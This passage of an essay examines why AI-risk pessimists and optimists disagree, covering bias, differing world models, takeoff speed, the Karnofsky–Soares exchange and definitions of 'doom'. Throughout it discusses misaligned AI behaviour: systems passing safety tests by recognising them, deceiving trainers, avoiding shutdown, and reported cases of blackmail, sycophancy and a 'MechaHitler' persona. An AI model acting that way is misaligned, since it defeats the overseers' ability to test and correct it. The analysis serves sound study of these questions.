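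Voting can further reduce the supply of criticism. Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI, gave an example in *ricraz's shortform*. He had argued that LessWrong's standards of reasoning were too low for solid intellectual progress, and readers voted a couple of his comments below zero, which he thought had never happened to him before. Those readers may have found the comments weak. Some criticism is also well received on the forum. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) called it a mistake that he, Open Philanthropy and others had pushed so hard to express alignment ideas in the terms of mainstream machine learning, and that post reached 106 points.

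Departures can shift a group's opinion even if nobody in it changes their mind. If five safety researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 75%, their average is 40%. If the least worried one leaves because the work seems unnecessary, the average of the other four is about 49%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, for example, quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current methods would be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

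### The charge against the pessimists

Sempere put the chance of doom at about 10% and thought that anyone who gave 70% or 80% within their lifetime was probably wrong. He had taken part in ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that CFAR organized until 2019, and much of his suspicion came from what he saw there. He wrote that isolating people from their ordinary lives made them more receptive to strange ideas, whether or not the ideas were true. He also noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area tended to become more worried about AI, and he suspected that local leaders treated high estimates as a mark of rationality.

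Another alleged source of bias is that it is flattering to be one of the few who see the end coming. Sempere quotes a CFAR cofounder, who had since left, as saying that the organization "fetishized the end of the world" and used its workshops partly to frighten people about AI and draw them into projects like MIRI's. A reader who had attended workshops in 2013 and 2018 replied that neither had seemed dishonest. Both accounts are personal impressions. An instructor at ESPR told Sempere that the camp had tried to fix these problems after it separated from CFAR.

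Sempere's most specific example concerns how the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe, by breaking the path to it into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Soares argued that this method, which tends to give lower totals, is biased. Sempere thought Soares might be right and wanted to give the objection some weight, but he felt that his social circle expected him to treat the matter as closed. A defender of high estimates agreed that treating it as closed would be a mistake, and said that Soares's arguments were good but had not debunked the alternative.

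Outside critics make a broader version of the complaint. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) traces the bold predictions AI researchers have made since the field's early days to vague core concepts, the worldviews of the people involved, and the temptation to profit from the turmoil around AI. This criticism applies equally to companies that promise abundance and people who predict extinction. Sempere (2025) repeated his charge on Bluesky, writing that some people badly want particular threat models to be right and "bend evidence to fit their notions."

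Sempere acknowledged that putting his unease into words might lead to rationalization, and that he was largely answering views he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held. His distrust led him to discount claims that very capable AI was coming soon, and on that question the people he distrusted have so far been more accurate than he was.

### Ngo's charge against the laboratories

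The corresponding case against the optimists starts with pay. An employee of an AI company has a salary, colleagues and often a reputation that depend on the work being acceptable, and the work is easier to do if the danger looks manageable. In 2026 Ngo began publishing a long retrospective on the alignment field that describes from the inside how this happens. In the second part, *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that researchers who meant to advance alignment faster than AI's general capabilities did a great deal to advance capabilities instead.

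In his account, the trouble began when researchers started to justify projects by comparing them with what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe that alternative, so researchers could choose whichever version made their project look best. At OpenAI, for example, some alignment researchers worked on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the web, partly on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

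Ngo's best example is the "overhang" argument. If AI software falls behind the available hardware, it may later catch up in a sudden and dangerous jump, so it could be safer to make progress early. He found people using this argument to defend faster work on algorithms, more investment and more public awareness of what AI can do. Each time, they assumed that some other bottleneck would keep the overall pace down. Safety researchers found reasons to speed up so many inputs that few bottlenecks were left.

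Ngo includes himself in this criticism. He once strongly downvoted a post about the community's failure to criticize AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI. He also accepted Sam Altman's claim that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a hardware overhang, until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. He describes his earlier reaction as flinching away from the thought that Altman might not mean what he said.

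According to Ngo, conformity kept such errors in place. Members feared criticizing powerful people in public and had a strong norm of assuming good faith, so it never became common knowledge who was rationalizing. Funding also followed prestige. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and later wrote that MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements had been the most important fact about it for him. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and MIRI $3.75 million. When it announced the OpenAI grant, it disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Ties like these make it harder for the people involved to conclude that a friend's life's work is a danger to the world, though they don't make a judgment wrong.

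Ngo extends the charge to politics, arguing that Anthropic mixed alignment with ideological control when it trained its models to be "harmless". He also argues that rationalists paid little attention to online censorship because it mostly affected right-wingers they found distasteful. This is the weakest part of his case, because he says he has followed the subject little since leaving OpenAI and offers no evidence about why rationalists ignored it. Bias in how a chatbot discusses gay marriage would also explain little of the disagreement about extinction.

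### Replies to Ngo

Some replies supported him. A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague wrote that money and status create an "epistemic distortion field" in which people come to believe that what they are doing helps. He thought intelligence gives no protection, because cleverer people produce cleverer justifications. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable and chose not to publish or pursue them. It received almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He added that people praised for integrity have often worked at a leading company first, because someone who refuses from the start never gets noticed. Ngo agreed that his own money and prestige came from OpenAI and that this should make readers more skeptical of him.

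The longest rebuttal came from the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check. He accepted that his policy was much the same as Christiano's, and that he should stop if it had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had assumed the harm without weighing it against the benefits. Today's models mostly don't cause the havoc they could, and their reasoning is often readable. He thought safety work deserved some of the credit. He also thought almost any progress on alignment would make AI products more valuable, so higher sales were weak evidence of a mistake.

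Ngo replied that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened without this research, and that he cared more about how much people had been rationalizing. His case is incomplete, because the same uncertainty prevents anyone from showing that the researchers did harm or that they helped. Another commenter explained the outcome more simply, saying that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, so an honest effort at both would have advanced capabilities more.

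Wei Dai, a longtime member of the community, raised a different objection. The early period that Ngo admires as clear-headed included a plan for MIRI to build a self-improving friendly AI itself, with a small team and perhaps only one philosopher. If that plan was as unrealistic as it now sounds, overconfidence on a grand scale predates the large salaries.

Ngo also criticized Amodei for being unwilling to hold back a paper that sped up the field, but retracted this when readers produced further evidence. The correction is a small part of a very long post, but it shows how easily someone can misjudge another person's motives, even with years of inside experience.

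### What the charge leaves open

Everyone in the dispute can accuse everyone else of bias. A pessimist can point to the optimist's salary, and the optimist can reply that a safety researcher's job depends on the problem remaining unsolved. Even if both are right, their accusations aren't evidence about superintelligence. Ngo's account illustrates the difference between bias and error. He thinks Christiano's decision to work at OpenAI did lasting damage, but also that events have vindicated Christiano's forecast that AI would advance much more gradually than Yudkowsky expected.

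One side may also have more arguments because it is right, without any selection effect. For example, there are more good arguments that the Earth is round than that it is flat. Sempere's colleague conceded a similar point about evolution, whose defenders compiled large collections of replies to creationists and were right. The difference from AI is that people can check the shape of the Earth without relying on anyone's collection of arguments.

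A reader of Sempere's essay offered a better defense of the pessimists. Unequal effort matters a lot when people are looking for the tenth argument but much less by the thousandth, when they have found most of what there is. Paying capable skeptics to search for a year would test this. In the invented example, 495 considerations against catastrophe are still undiscovered, so the skeptics should find new ones quickly. If they mostly came back with objections that the forum had already discussed, the imbalance in known arguments would probably be real rather than a result of unequal effort.

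Changes of mind that go against a person's interests are also informative. Garriga-Alonso lost his job because of his conclusion. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, who runs a program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Neither case fits the idea that safety workers always protect the importance of their field. But these are only two people, and someone can also become more optimistic because optimism has become more common among their colleagues.

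Stronger evidence would come from recording people's credences before they apply to a laboratory or move to the Bay Area, and again several years later. If those who got the job became less worried than equally qualified applicants who narrowly missed it, the job probably changed their minds. If the two groups had differed from the start, the cause would be selection. Even then, some of the change might be honest learning from colleagues. An experiment in which peers' opinions were a strong crux is ambiguous in the same way, since people may follow their peers out of loyalty or because they reasonably trust them. In models of polarized networks, lasting camps can form even when nobody is protecting a salary or a reputation.

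How people respond when a reason they gave stops holding is also revealing. Someone who justified speeding up other parts of AI research by pointing to hardware limits should reconsider if they come to believe that software alone could produce an explosion of progress. Ngo points out that many people in AI safety now take that possibility seriously, and he argues that the worldview behind the overhang arguments is therefore no longer coherent. The head of Anthropic's oversight team agreed that the overhang arguments look bad in retrospect, but he had other reasons for his work and kept doing it.

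The same test applies to the pessimists. Many of their early arguments were about an AI quite unlike a language model, and Sempere lowered his estimate partly because he doubted that all of the old concerns carried over. The reader who defended the pessimists against him said that deep learning had raised his own estimate, because it produces systems whose inner workings nobody understands. This could be a rationalization or a good new argument for an old conclusion. Ngo proposes that individuals publicly state the cruxes behind their decisions and say so when events contradict them, to make the difference easier to see. Replacing one reason would prove little, but if someone found a new reason for the same conclusion every time, it would be hard to argue that they merely had a different view of the evidence.

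## The case that the sides hold different models of the world

A person's world model is the set of linked assumptions they use to interpret evidence. Two people with different world models can look at the same test result, apply the rules of probability correctly, and end up disagreeing more than before. If disagreements about AI work this way, they could last for decades without anyone being biased or dishonest.

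### One result, two readings

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system behaves well in a safety test. Ann starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the system is misaligned. She believes a misaligned system would notice the test and behave well in order to pass, so she thinks good behavior is equally likely either way. Ben starts at 10%. He thinks the system would behave well with probability 0.9 if it were aligned and 0.3 if it were misaligned. By Bayes' rule, his new credence in misalignment is

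(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 3.6%.

Ann stays at 50%, because a result that is equally likely under both possibilities can't favor either. The gap between them has grown from 40 points to about 46, although both updated correctly.

More passes would not bring Ann and Ben closer to agreement. After a second, independent pass, Ben would be at about 1.2% and Ann would still be at 50%. A failure on the first test would have narrowed the gap by raising Ben's estimate from 10% to about 44%.

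In what psychologists call belief polarization, two people with opposing views see the same data and both become more confident. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that this can follow from correct reasoning, though many psychologists have treated it as a clear sign of irrationality. In one of the paper's examples, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they reach opposite conclusions about who is the stronger player.

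Ann and Ben do not polarize in this sense, because Ann's belief never changes. They also disagree about how likely each result would be. Jern and colleagues thought it obvious that people who disagree about this can draw very different conclusions, so they studied people who agree on how likely every result would be in every circumstance and differ only in their starting beliefs about the circumstances. The beliefs of two such people must move in the same direction if the result depends only on the hypothesis in question, but they can move apart if the result also depends on some other factor.

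For AI, the other factor might be whether the system can recognize a test. Suppose Ann and Ben both accept these invented chances of a flawless record:

| | If aligned | If misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| System can recognize tests | 60% | 90% |
| System cannot recognize tests | 60% | 20% |

An aligned system makes some honest mistakes, while a misaligned one that knows it is being tested avoids making any. Ann is 90% sure that the system can recognize tests, and Ben is 90% sure that it can't. After both see a flawless record, Ann's probability that the system is misaligned rises from 50% to 58%, while Ben's falls from 10% to about 5%.

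In a 1991 study by the psychologist Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that caused no disaster. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and the opponents became more certain that it isn't. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have expected breakdowns and judged the technology by how well operators contain them, while the opponents may have seen any breakdown as a sign of danger. They claim only that Plous's results don't rule out this explanation. People can read the news in the same two ways when an AI company finds a model misbehaving and fixes it before release.

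They also ran an experiment in which 417 people judged which of two classes of disease a patient had, and then saw two conflicting test results. In one condition, a perfect Bayesian would have become more confident in the first diagnosis. When the experimenters pointed out that both tests could not be right, 43% of people in that condition became more confident, compared with 22% in a control group. Without the reminder, most often people became less confident. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the study in 2025 with 314 American adults, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*. Again, more people became more confident than in the control group, 45% against 31%. But the average change in confidence was about the same in both groups, and people polarized less than a perfect Bayesian would have. The results best fitted a reasoner who can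 consider only two hypotheses at a time.

These experiments used made-up diseases and gave participants their priors. They make it plausible that honest people sometimes polarize for good reasons. To apply this to AI, one has to show that the two sides hold different background assumptions. Researchers have looked for such differences in surveys and podcast interviews, and the two sides have described many of them in print.

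### Which past cases AI resembles

People have no superintelligence to study, so they reason from things they think it resembles. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to natural selection. Someone who knew only that evolution rewards survival and reproduction would have had trouble predicting that humans would love ice cream. They argue that developers likewise can't predict what an AI will want once it has more power, even if they know what they trained it to do.

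Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison between natural selection and AI training. They are the founders of Mechanize, a startup that works on automating human labor. They point out that natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts all of the network's connections directly, which they think is more like how a brain learns. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, so in this case "You do get what you train for."

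Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended the book in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He accepts that engineers have tools evolution lacked, but thinks these are very unlikely to be enough if companies race to superintelligence. He also restates the argument without appealing to evolution. Training for success, he argues, tends to produce a mind with many conflicting drives that happen to balance out into good performance during training. He adds that today's systems show signs of such drives, and that companies suppress the symptoms without understanding the causes.

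People's priors depend largely on what they compare AI to. Barnett and colleagues compare it to cars, planes and electricity, which engineers made safer by building them, watching them fail and improving them. Someone who starts from those technologies will need strong evidence to expect extinction. A person who starts from human evolution instead will doubt that an AI will want what its makers wanted, unless the evidence is strong. The two sides have no agreed way to decide which comparison is better, though both can at least examine the mechanism behind the point about the genome.

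### How far to trust a long argument

The case for AI catastrophe has many steps, and people disagree about whether that makes catastrophe unlikely. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objected that the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book requires a series of unlikely events, in which the AI builds biological weapons, blackmails everyone in its way, and escapes the authorities' notice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the AI in the story tries several plans at once and keeps others in reserve, so people are not safe just because one plan fails.

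The choice between these pictures greatly affects the estimated probability of catastrophe. If catastrophe requires five independent events, each 80% likely, its probability is 33%. If any one of five independent failures is enough, and each is 20% likely, its probability is 67%. Soares says he is very confident of doom because he believes there are many separate ways to fail, though he is less sure about each one.

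Some people distrust long abstract arguments because they have seen many clever arguments for startling conclusions turn out to be wrong. They give a new one little weight unless data support it, even when they can't find a flaw. Others think that someone who can't find a flaw in an argument should take its conclusion seriously. Both policies have some justification, and which works better depends on how reliable such arguments have been on similar subjects, but people also disagree about which subjects are similar.

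A person who rejects one argument for danger can also stop looking for others. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that many people find it implausible that a superintelligence would turn against humanity, and therefore dismiss the whole risk. He thinks this is a mistake because the main danger is the power superintelligence would give to whoever uses it. Someone who shares this view could be very worried about AI while agreeing with much of what the optimists say about alignment.

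### Whether present systems are informative

The Mechanize essay argues mainly from evidence that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, yet these systems are rarely if ever caught plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly and many different goals could produce the same behavior. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would cast suspicion on anyone. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

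Barnett and colleagues also examine six pieces of evidence for "alien" drives from the online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. These include Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. They reply that blackmail, antisemitism and flattery are all human failings, and that the systems seldom show them. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models and have always explained afterwards why new evidence was compatible with their theory. They call the theory unfalsifiable and its method closer to theology than to science.

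Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay accepts only one kind of evidence. One argued that systems may not show the relevant behavior until they are very capable, so its absence today means little. The same reader argued that being able to work out how a future AI might deceive its trainers is already a reason for concern, and that when researchers do get a current system to behave this way, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. On this view, demanding data from present systems assumes that they are a good guide to much stronger ones, which is what the two sides disagree about.

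The reply is right about arguments that rest only on the good behavior of today's AI systems, but it doesn't answer the whole complaint. Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. They ask for a theory that makes some testable prediction about the systems that come before it, and a theory about what current training methods produce ought to make a few such predictions.

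Probability theory also limits how Yudkowsky and Soares can treat the evidence. If bad behavior raises the probability of misalignment, good behavior must lower it at least slightly. For example, if misaligned systems misbehave in 10% of tests and aligned ones in 2%, each failure multiplies the odds of misalignment by five, while each pass reduces them by only about 8%. It then takes about nineteen passes to cancel one failure. Someone can therefore consistently give the blackmail a lot of weight and an ordinary friendly chat very little, but cannot ignore the chat entirely. Even millions of friendly chats add up to much less evidence than they would if they were independent, because a system that hid its goals in one conversation would probably hide them in the others.

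The comparison with the coworker also depends on prior knowledge. People have met many coworkers and know that almost none of them are poisoners, but nobody has comparable experience with minds made by gradient descent. Another reader thought the argument over "alien" and "human" drives was beside the point because a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous to anyone with different preferences.

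Soares doubts that evidence from weak systems will carry over because he expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly start to work across many new areas but its alignment does not. Safety properties that held earlier would then break. Bensinger stresses that MIRI considers research on current models relevant to superintelligence, but insufficient. MacAskill asked in reply how anyone can be so confident that it is insufficient, especially if researchers will also have help from AIs of roughly human ability.

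### Whether gradual progress leaves room to correct mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before an AI could kill everyone and a time after. They argue that engineers can test safety measures only in the first period, while the AI is too weak to resist them. Those measures must then work on the first try in the second period, "because if a superintelligence tries to kill us it will succeed."

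The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. In the book's main story, AI progress stalls at around human level, and humanity still loses. Bensinger illustrates the argument with a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, it will eventually be large enough for a coup to succeed. Tests of the general's loyalty from when he was too weak to rebel don't reliably predict what he will do then.

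MacAskill thinks the book skips the most important period, when AI moves from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. During that time, people could use huge amounts of AI labor to help align the next generation of systems, and they would learn much more about what the first superintelligences will be like. He thinks the right question is whether humans can align or control a system slightly weaker than general AI, then whether humans and that system together can align the next one, and so on. In his view, nobody has to align a superintelligence using only what people know today. He calls it "misguided" to say that a gradual ramp-up has little or no value.

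MacAskill does not expect the ramp to be slow. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years' worth of progress at current rates will happen in one year, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger acceleration. Bensinger misread some of MacAskill's policy views in his reply, but his argument about the general doesn't depend on them.

Others have taken positions between these two. Barnett and colleagues point out that there are many degrees of power between helplessness and world domination. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to spend time in a similar position, where people can observe problems and fix them. Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk made a narrower claim in the comments on Max Harms's *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She said that gradual progress doesn't guarantee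 safety, but that the book shows only that present techniques might fail, when it needs to show that they certainly will. She would agree with a book that called the danger unacceptably high.

The length of the middle period matters too. MIRI's essay *The Problem* argues that AI probably won't stay near the level of the best human scientists for long, because connecting ten times as many chips is much easier than evolving a larger brain. Jeffrey Ladish, who defended the book against several of Collier's criticisms, thinks Yudkowsky was wrong to expect AI to cross the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein very quickly. If AIs stay in that gap long enough, they might help with alignment. Mowshowitz calls this a major source of hope, although he expects the period to last years rather than decades.

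Extra time helps only if the problems that appear during it resemble the later ones closely enough for people to learn from them, and if AIs can do useful alignment research before they become dangerous. Bensinger doubts the second condition because he thinks an AI too limited to notice its own misaligned preferences is probably also too limited to do the research. Karnofsky and Soares had already discussed almost exactly this question at length.

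### Karnofsky and Soares find a crux

In late 2022, Soares told Karnofsky that his writing on AI risk had left out a key difficulty. They discussed it at length on Slack, and Karnofsky wrote a summary that they revised until both were reasonably happy with it. Karnofsky thought they had probably spent more time on the summary than on the discussion. He published it as *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023).

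They agreed on a lot. Both thought a powerful AI would be dangerous if it pursued useful subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, and did not reliably avoid obviously terrible actions. They also agreed that developers who rewarded AIs for ever more ambitious results would probably get systems that avoid terrible actions only when somebody could catch them.

To isolate the disagreement, they considered a training method that Karnofsky chose because it was simple and relatively safe. Developers build a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, which becomes capable of doing the work of a top alignment researcher. They then use very little further training, perhaps ten episodes, to make it imitate one such researcher, Alice. Alice wouldn't do anything terrible, so a perfect imitation of her would be safe. If the method had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and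 powerful AI, Karnofsky would think humanity might get lucky with more realistic methods. If the chance was 10% or less, he would think success required a major advance.

Soares was about 85% confident that this kind of training would lead to danger. His argument has three main steps:

- Original research regularly reaches points where the plan no longer says what to do next. To continue as Alice would, the AI has to learn general habits such as reconsidering its goals, keeping its options open and removing obstacles.
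- Human behavior is full of examples of these habits, but it contains far fewer examples that would teach an AI real decency. Even someone who secretly wanted to conquer the world wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because it would be a poor plan. The AI can therefore predict Alice's behavior without learning why she is harmless.
- When the AI enters unfamiliar territory, it will notice and correct mistakes that cost it power or options. Nothing similar corrects its mistakes about which actions are terrible.

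An AI without the habits in the first step would wander around uselessly, so Soares thinks the method produces an AI that is either dangerous or of little help.

Karnofsky thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach an AI to avoid terrible actions, even in strange situations. He also thought an AI could do excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways" and without reflecting much on its own goals. He considered the second point the more important crux, because if Soares was right about what research requires, Karnofsky would also find safe behavior much less plausible. One reader of the Karnofsky summary had noticed a similar difference with Soares. Soares thinks the main obstacle to research is people's failure to see where their ideas are wrong and let go of them, whereas the reader thought finding the right ideas among an enormous number of possibilities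 was harder.

Soares and Karnofsky could not get much further. Soares traced his confidence to an imaginary game he had often played against himself. One player describes how the AI could go wrong, the other names some training data that would have prevented it, and they continue until one of them has to say something far-fetched. He admitted the game is hard to play with another person, because "it's all made-up bullshit" and the players may not agree on who is being less realistic. Karnofsky could imagine reaching about 70% confidence after much more thought. But he did not trust Soares to have thought about the question as well as Soares believed. He also had the impression, though he said he was not at all confident in it, that Christiano and other researchers understood the intuition and rejected it.

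The exchange changed Karnofsky's views somewhat. He saw a plausible way alignment could be very hard that he had not considered before, although he wasn't sure his p(doom) had changed. He also proposed a test. Soares should update if AIs trained by roughly current methods, and still silly in many ways, became the main contributors to alignment papers comparable to several he named. Karnofsky would update if AIs often led research as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced no such work on alignment.

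Soares welcomed the attempt but doubted the signal would be clear, since people had often placed their hopes in alignment research he considered obviously hopeless. Karnofsky also saw that if he found the papers impressive and Soares did not, each would think events had supported his own view.

### Intuitions that are hard to put into words

When Soares described his imaginary game, he warned that the answer would probably be frustrating. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit had offered an explanation for this kind of difficulty in *Limits to Legibility* (2022). He compares human judgment to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo searches through sequences of possible moves, which anyone can follow. It also uses a neural network, trained on a huge number of earlier games, to estimate how promising a position is, and nobody can easily explain those estimates. Experts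 also rely on trained intuition, which they can't explain step by step.

Experts' arguments can be misleading, because an expert may reach a conclusion by intuition and then come up with a reason that sounds good. If an opponent refutes the reason, the expert keeps the conclusion, which never depended on it. To an observer this looks like stubbornness. Kulveit thinks the real difference between Christiano and Yudkowsky is often "taste", which affects how much weight each gives to an argument and how good or bad he thinks a possible future situation would be. A newcomer is like a Go novice watching two grandmasters disagree about a position. The novice could ask the grandmasters to play each other, but the newcomer can't test Christiano and Yudkowsky that way, because both are trying to prevent the same disaster.

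Kulveit suggests that people who rely on intuition should at least say what experience it comes from and how often it has been right. By that standard, intuitions about superintelligence have much less support than those of a Go grandmaster, who has played thousands of games and found out within hours who won. Yudkowsky and Christiano have thought about AI for many years, but neither has seen the result of an attempt to align a superintelligence. Their intuitions may be very good on questions where they have had feedback, such as which technical proposals contain errors, but still be unreliable about how such an attempt would turn out.

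In 1985 the philosopher Robert Fogelin described a more radical obstacle, which he called deep disagreement. He thought that arguments can settle a dispute only if both sides share enough background beliefs and standards to agree on what counts as a good reason. In a deep disagreement, the background beliefs themselves conflict, so each side's reasons mean little to the other. Both sides may be unbiased, consistent and well informed, and still have no rational way to settle the matter. One of his examples was abortion, where people can agree on all the biological facts and still disagree about the moral status of the fetus. A heated, long-running dispute is not necessarily deep in this sense.

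Most of the AI dispute seems to fall short of a deep disagreement. Karnofsky and Soares agreed on what would make an AI dangerous, on what would follow if Soares was right, and to some extent on which future events should change their minds. But they came close to a deep disagreement about which research counts as real progress on alignment, because each would use his own model to judge the evidence that was supposed to test that model.

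### Why the models do not converge

Saying that the two sides have different models can be little more than restating that they disagree. A world model consists of beliefs, which are supposed to respond to evidence and to the opinions of other competent people, so we still need to explain why the models differ. Aumann's theorem and the equal weight view both suggest that an able opponent's different model is itself a reason to doubt one's own.

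Ann's assumption that safety tests reveal nothing is an example. It explains why she ignores the results, but it is also a factual claim that researchers could check by giving hidden goals to some systems and not others, then seeing how often the tests told them apart. If the tests worked well, Ann would need another reason to ignore them, such as a belief that much stronger systems would be better at hiding their goals. That may be a good reason, but if she always falls back on a claim that nobody can test yet, she is prolonging her disagreement with Ben more than explaining it.

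People can also keep holding two different models for a long time because the models predict the same things. People with different models normally converge as they see more of the same evidence, but only where the models predict different results. If the pessimists' and optimists' models differ mainly about what happens once AI can overpower humanity, years of shared observation may do little to show which is right. This is the best argument that the disagreement is reasonable, though it also gives both sides less reason to be confident.

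In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst points out that people can often predict which way their own opinions will drift. On the standard Bayesian account, a person's present credence must equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later, if they expect to reason well. Someone who expects to become more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area should therefore either be more worried already or doubt that the change will be rational. According to Dorst, accounts like that of Jern and colleagues cannot show how such predictable drift could be rational. He argues that it can be when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is not obvious how one should respond to it.

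Much of the evidence about AI is ambiguous in this sense, so Dorst's argument may excuse some of the drift. But it doesn't explain why a particular person ended up with one model rather than the other. Sempere's account of what rationality camps do to newcomers and Ngo's account of money and prestige are both possible explanations. Someone might adopt a model because respected friends hold it, then correctly interpret every new result in light of it.

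## The case that the sides mean different things by the outcome

Two people with the same world model can report very different p(doom) estimates if they differ on what counts as doom, by when and under what circumstances. Some of the gap between the sides may therefore come from how they define the term.

### What a p(doom) can refer to

People use "doom" for at least four outcomes:

- extinction, in which every human dies
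- the death of most people, after which the survivors might rebuild
- an AI takeover that leaves many people alive but without control of their future
- the permanent loss of most of the future's value, for example under a human dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow

These outcomes overlap. A takeover might kill everyone or hardly anyone, and a war fought with AI-designed weapons could kill most people without any takeover. Losing the future's value is the broadest outcome, because extinction would also cause it, and most people in the community would say that a takeover by a misaligned AI would too.

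A p(doom) figure also needs a deadline. In a survey of 75 people in the field from around 2021, the median chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% with no deadline and 5% within fifty years. Depending on the deadline, two people can look further apart than they are. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12% on the podcast Doom Debates, and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. A LessWrong reader discussing these figures gave 60% and 10%. The two differ fivefold on p(doom) but hardly at all on extinction by 2050. The reader thought Buterin had put too much of his probability of doom in the next few decades, and would probably raise the 12% if he considered how AI could ruin the future later or without killing everyone.

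Some figures are also conditional. "Everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence" is a weaker claim than "everyone will die", because perhaps nobody will build it. People giving a figure may assume that developers use present methods, or they may allow for better ones. They may assume that governments go on regulating AI as little as they do now, or guess how governments will respond.

### One person, several truthful answers

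Suppose Dana gives a 5% chance to extinction caused by AI, 10% to an AI takeover with survivors, 15% to a lasting loss of most of the future's value while humans stay in charge, and 70% to none of these. She can truthfully report a p(doom) of 5% if she counts only extinction, 15% if she also counts takeover, or 30% if she counts all three bad outcomes.

Now suppose that all the extinction and takeover risk comes from superintelligence, and that Dana thinks there is a 60% chance that someone will build it. If someone does, her estimate of the chance of extinction is 0.05 ÷ 0.6, or about 8%, and her estimate for takeover is 0.15 ÷ 0.6, or 25%. Suppose also that she thinks a fifth of the extinction risk falls before 2040.

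| Question Dana might be answering | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction before 2040? | 1% |
| Will AI ever cause human extinction? | 5% |
| Will it do so if someone builds superintelligence? | about 8% |
| Will AI take over, with or without survivors? | 15% |
| Will it do so if someone builds superintelligence? | 25% |
| Will humanity lose most of the future's value because of AI? | 30% |

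Her highest answer is thirty times her lowest, although she has not changed her mind about anything.

### Christiano's separate figures

*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks down Christiano's 2023 estimates for separate outcomes. His 22% chance of an AI takeover consists of a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over and a 7% chance that those systems don't, but build smarter ones that do. His 46% chance of an irreversibly ruined future consists of the 22% for takeover, 9% for most people dying in some other way, and 15% for everything else, such as humanity driving itself crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. So in about a third of the futures Christiano counts as ruined, AI neither takes over nor kills most people.

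Even these categories leave some cases unclear. One reader asked how to classify a dictatorship in which one immortal person uses AI to hold all political power. It might last a thousand years and then give way to something wonderful, so it would be neither a good future nor an irreversibly ruined one.

The conditions attached to estimates caused more confusion than the outcomes did. Another reader put the chance of disaster at 95% or more if AI governance is "non-existent or mostly ineffective". Christiano took this to mean that nobody makes any policy effort to prevent a takeover. He gave about 50% in that case, compared with his 22% given realistic efforts, and thought the difference between 50% and 95% reflected a real disagreement. The reader then explained that the condition was that whatever measures people try turn out to be insufficient for the actual risk. On that reading, 95% is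 nearly true by definition, because insufficient measures would prevent a disaster only by luck. The two had been answering different questions, even though the purpose of the discussion was to keep such questions separate. Some real disagreement remained, because the reader was fairly confident that the technical problem is hard, while Christiano felt he had very little idea how hard it is.

### A test for verbal disputes

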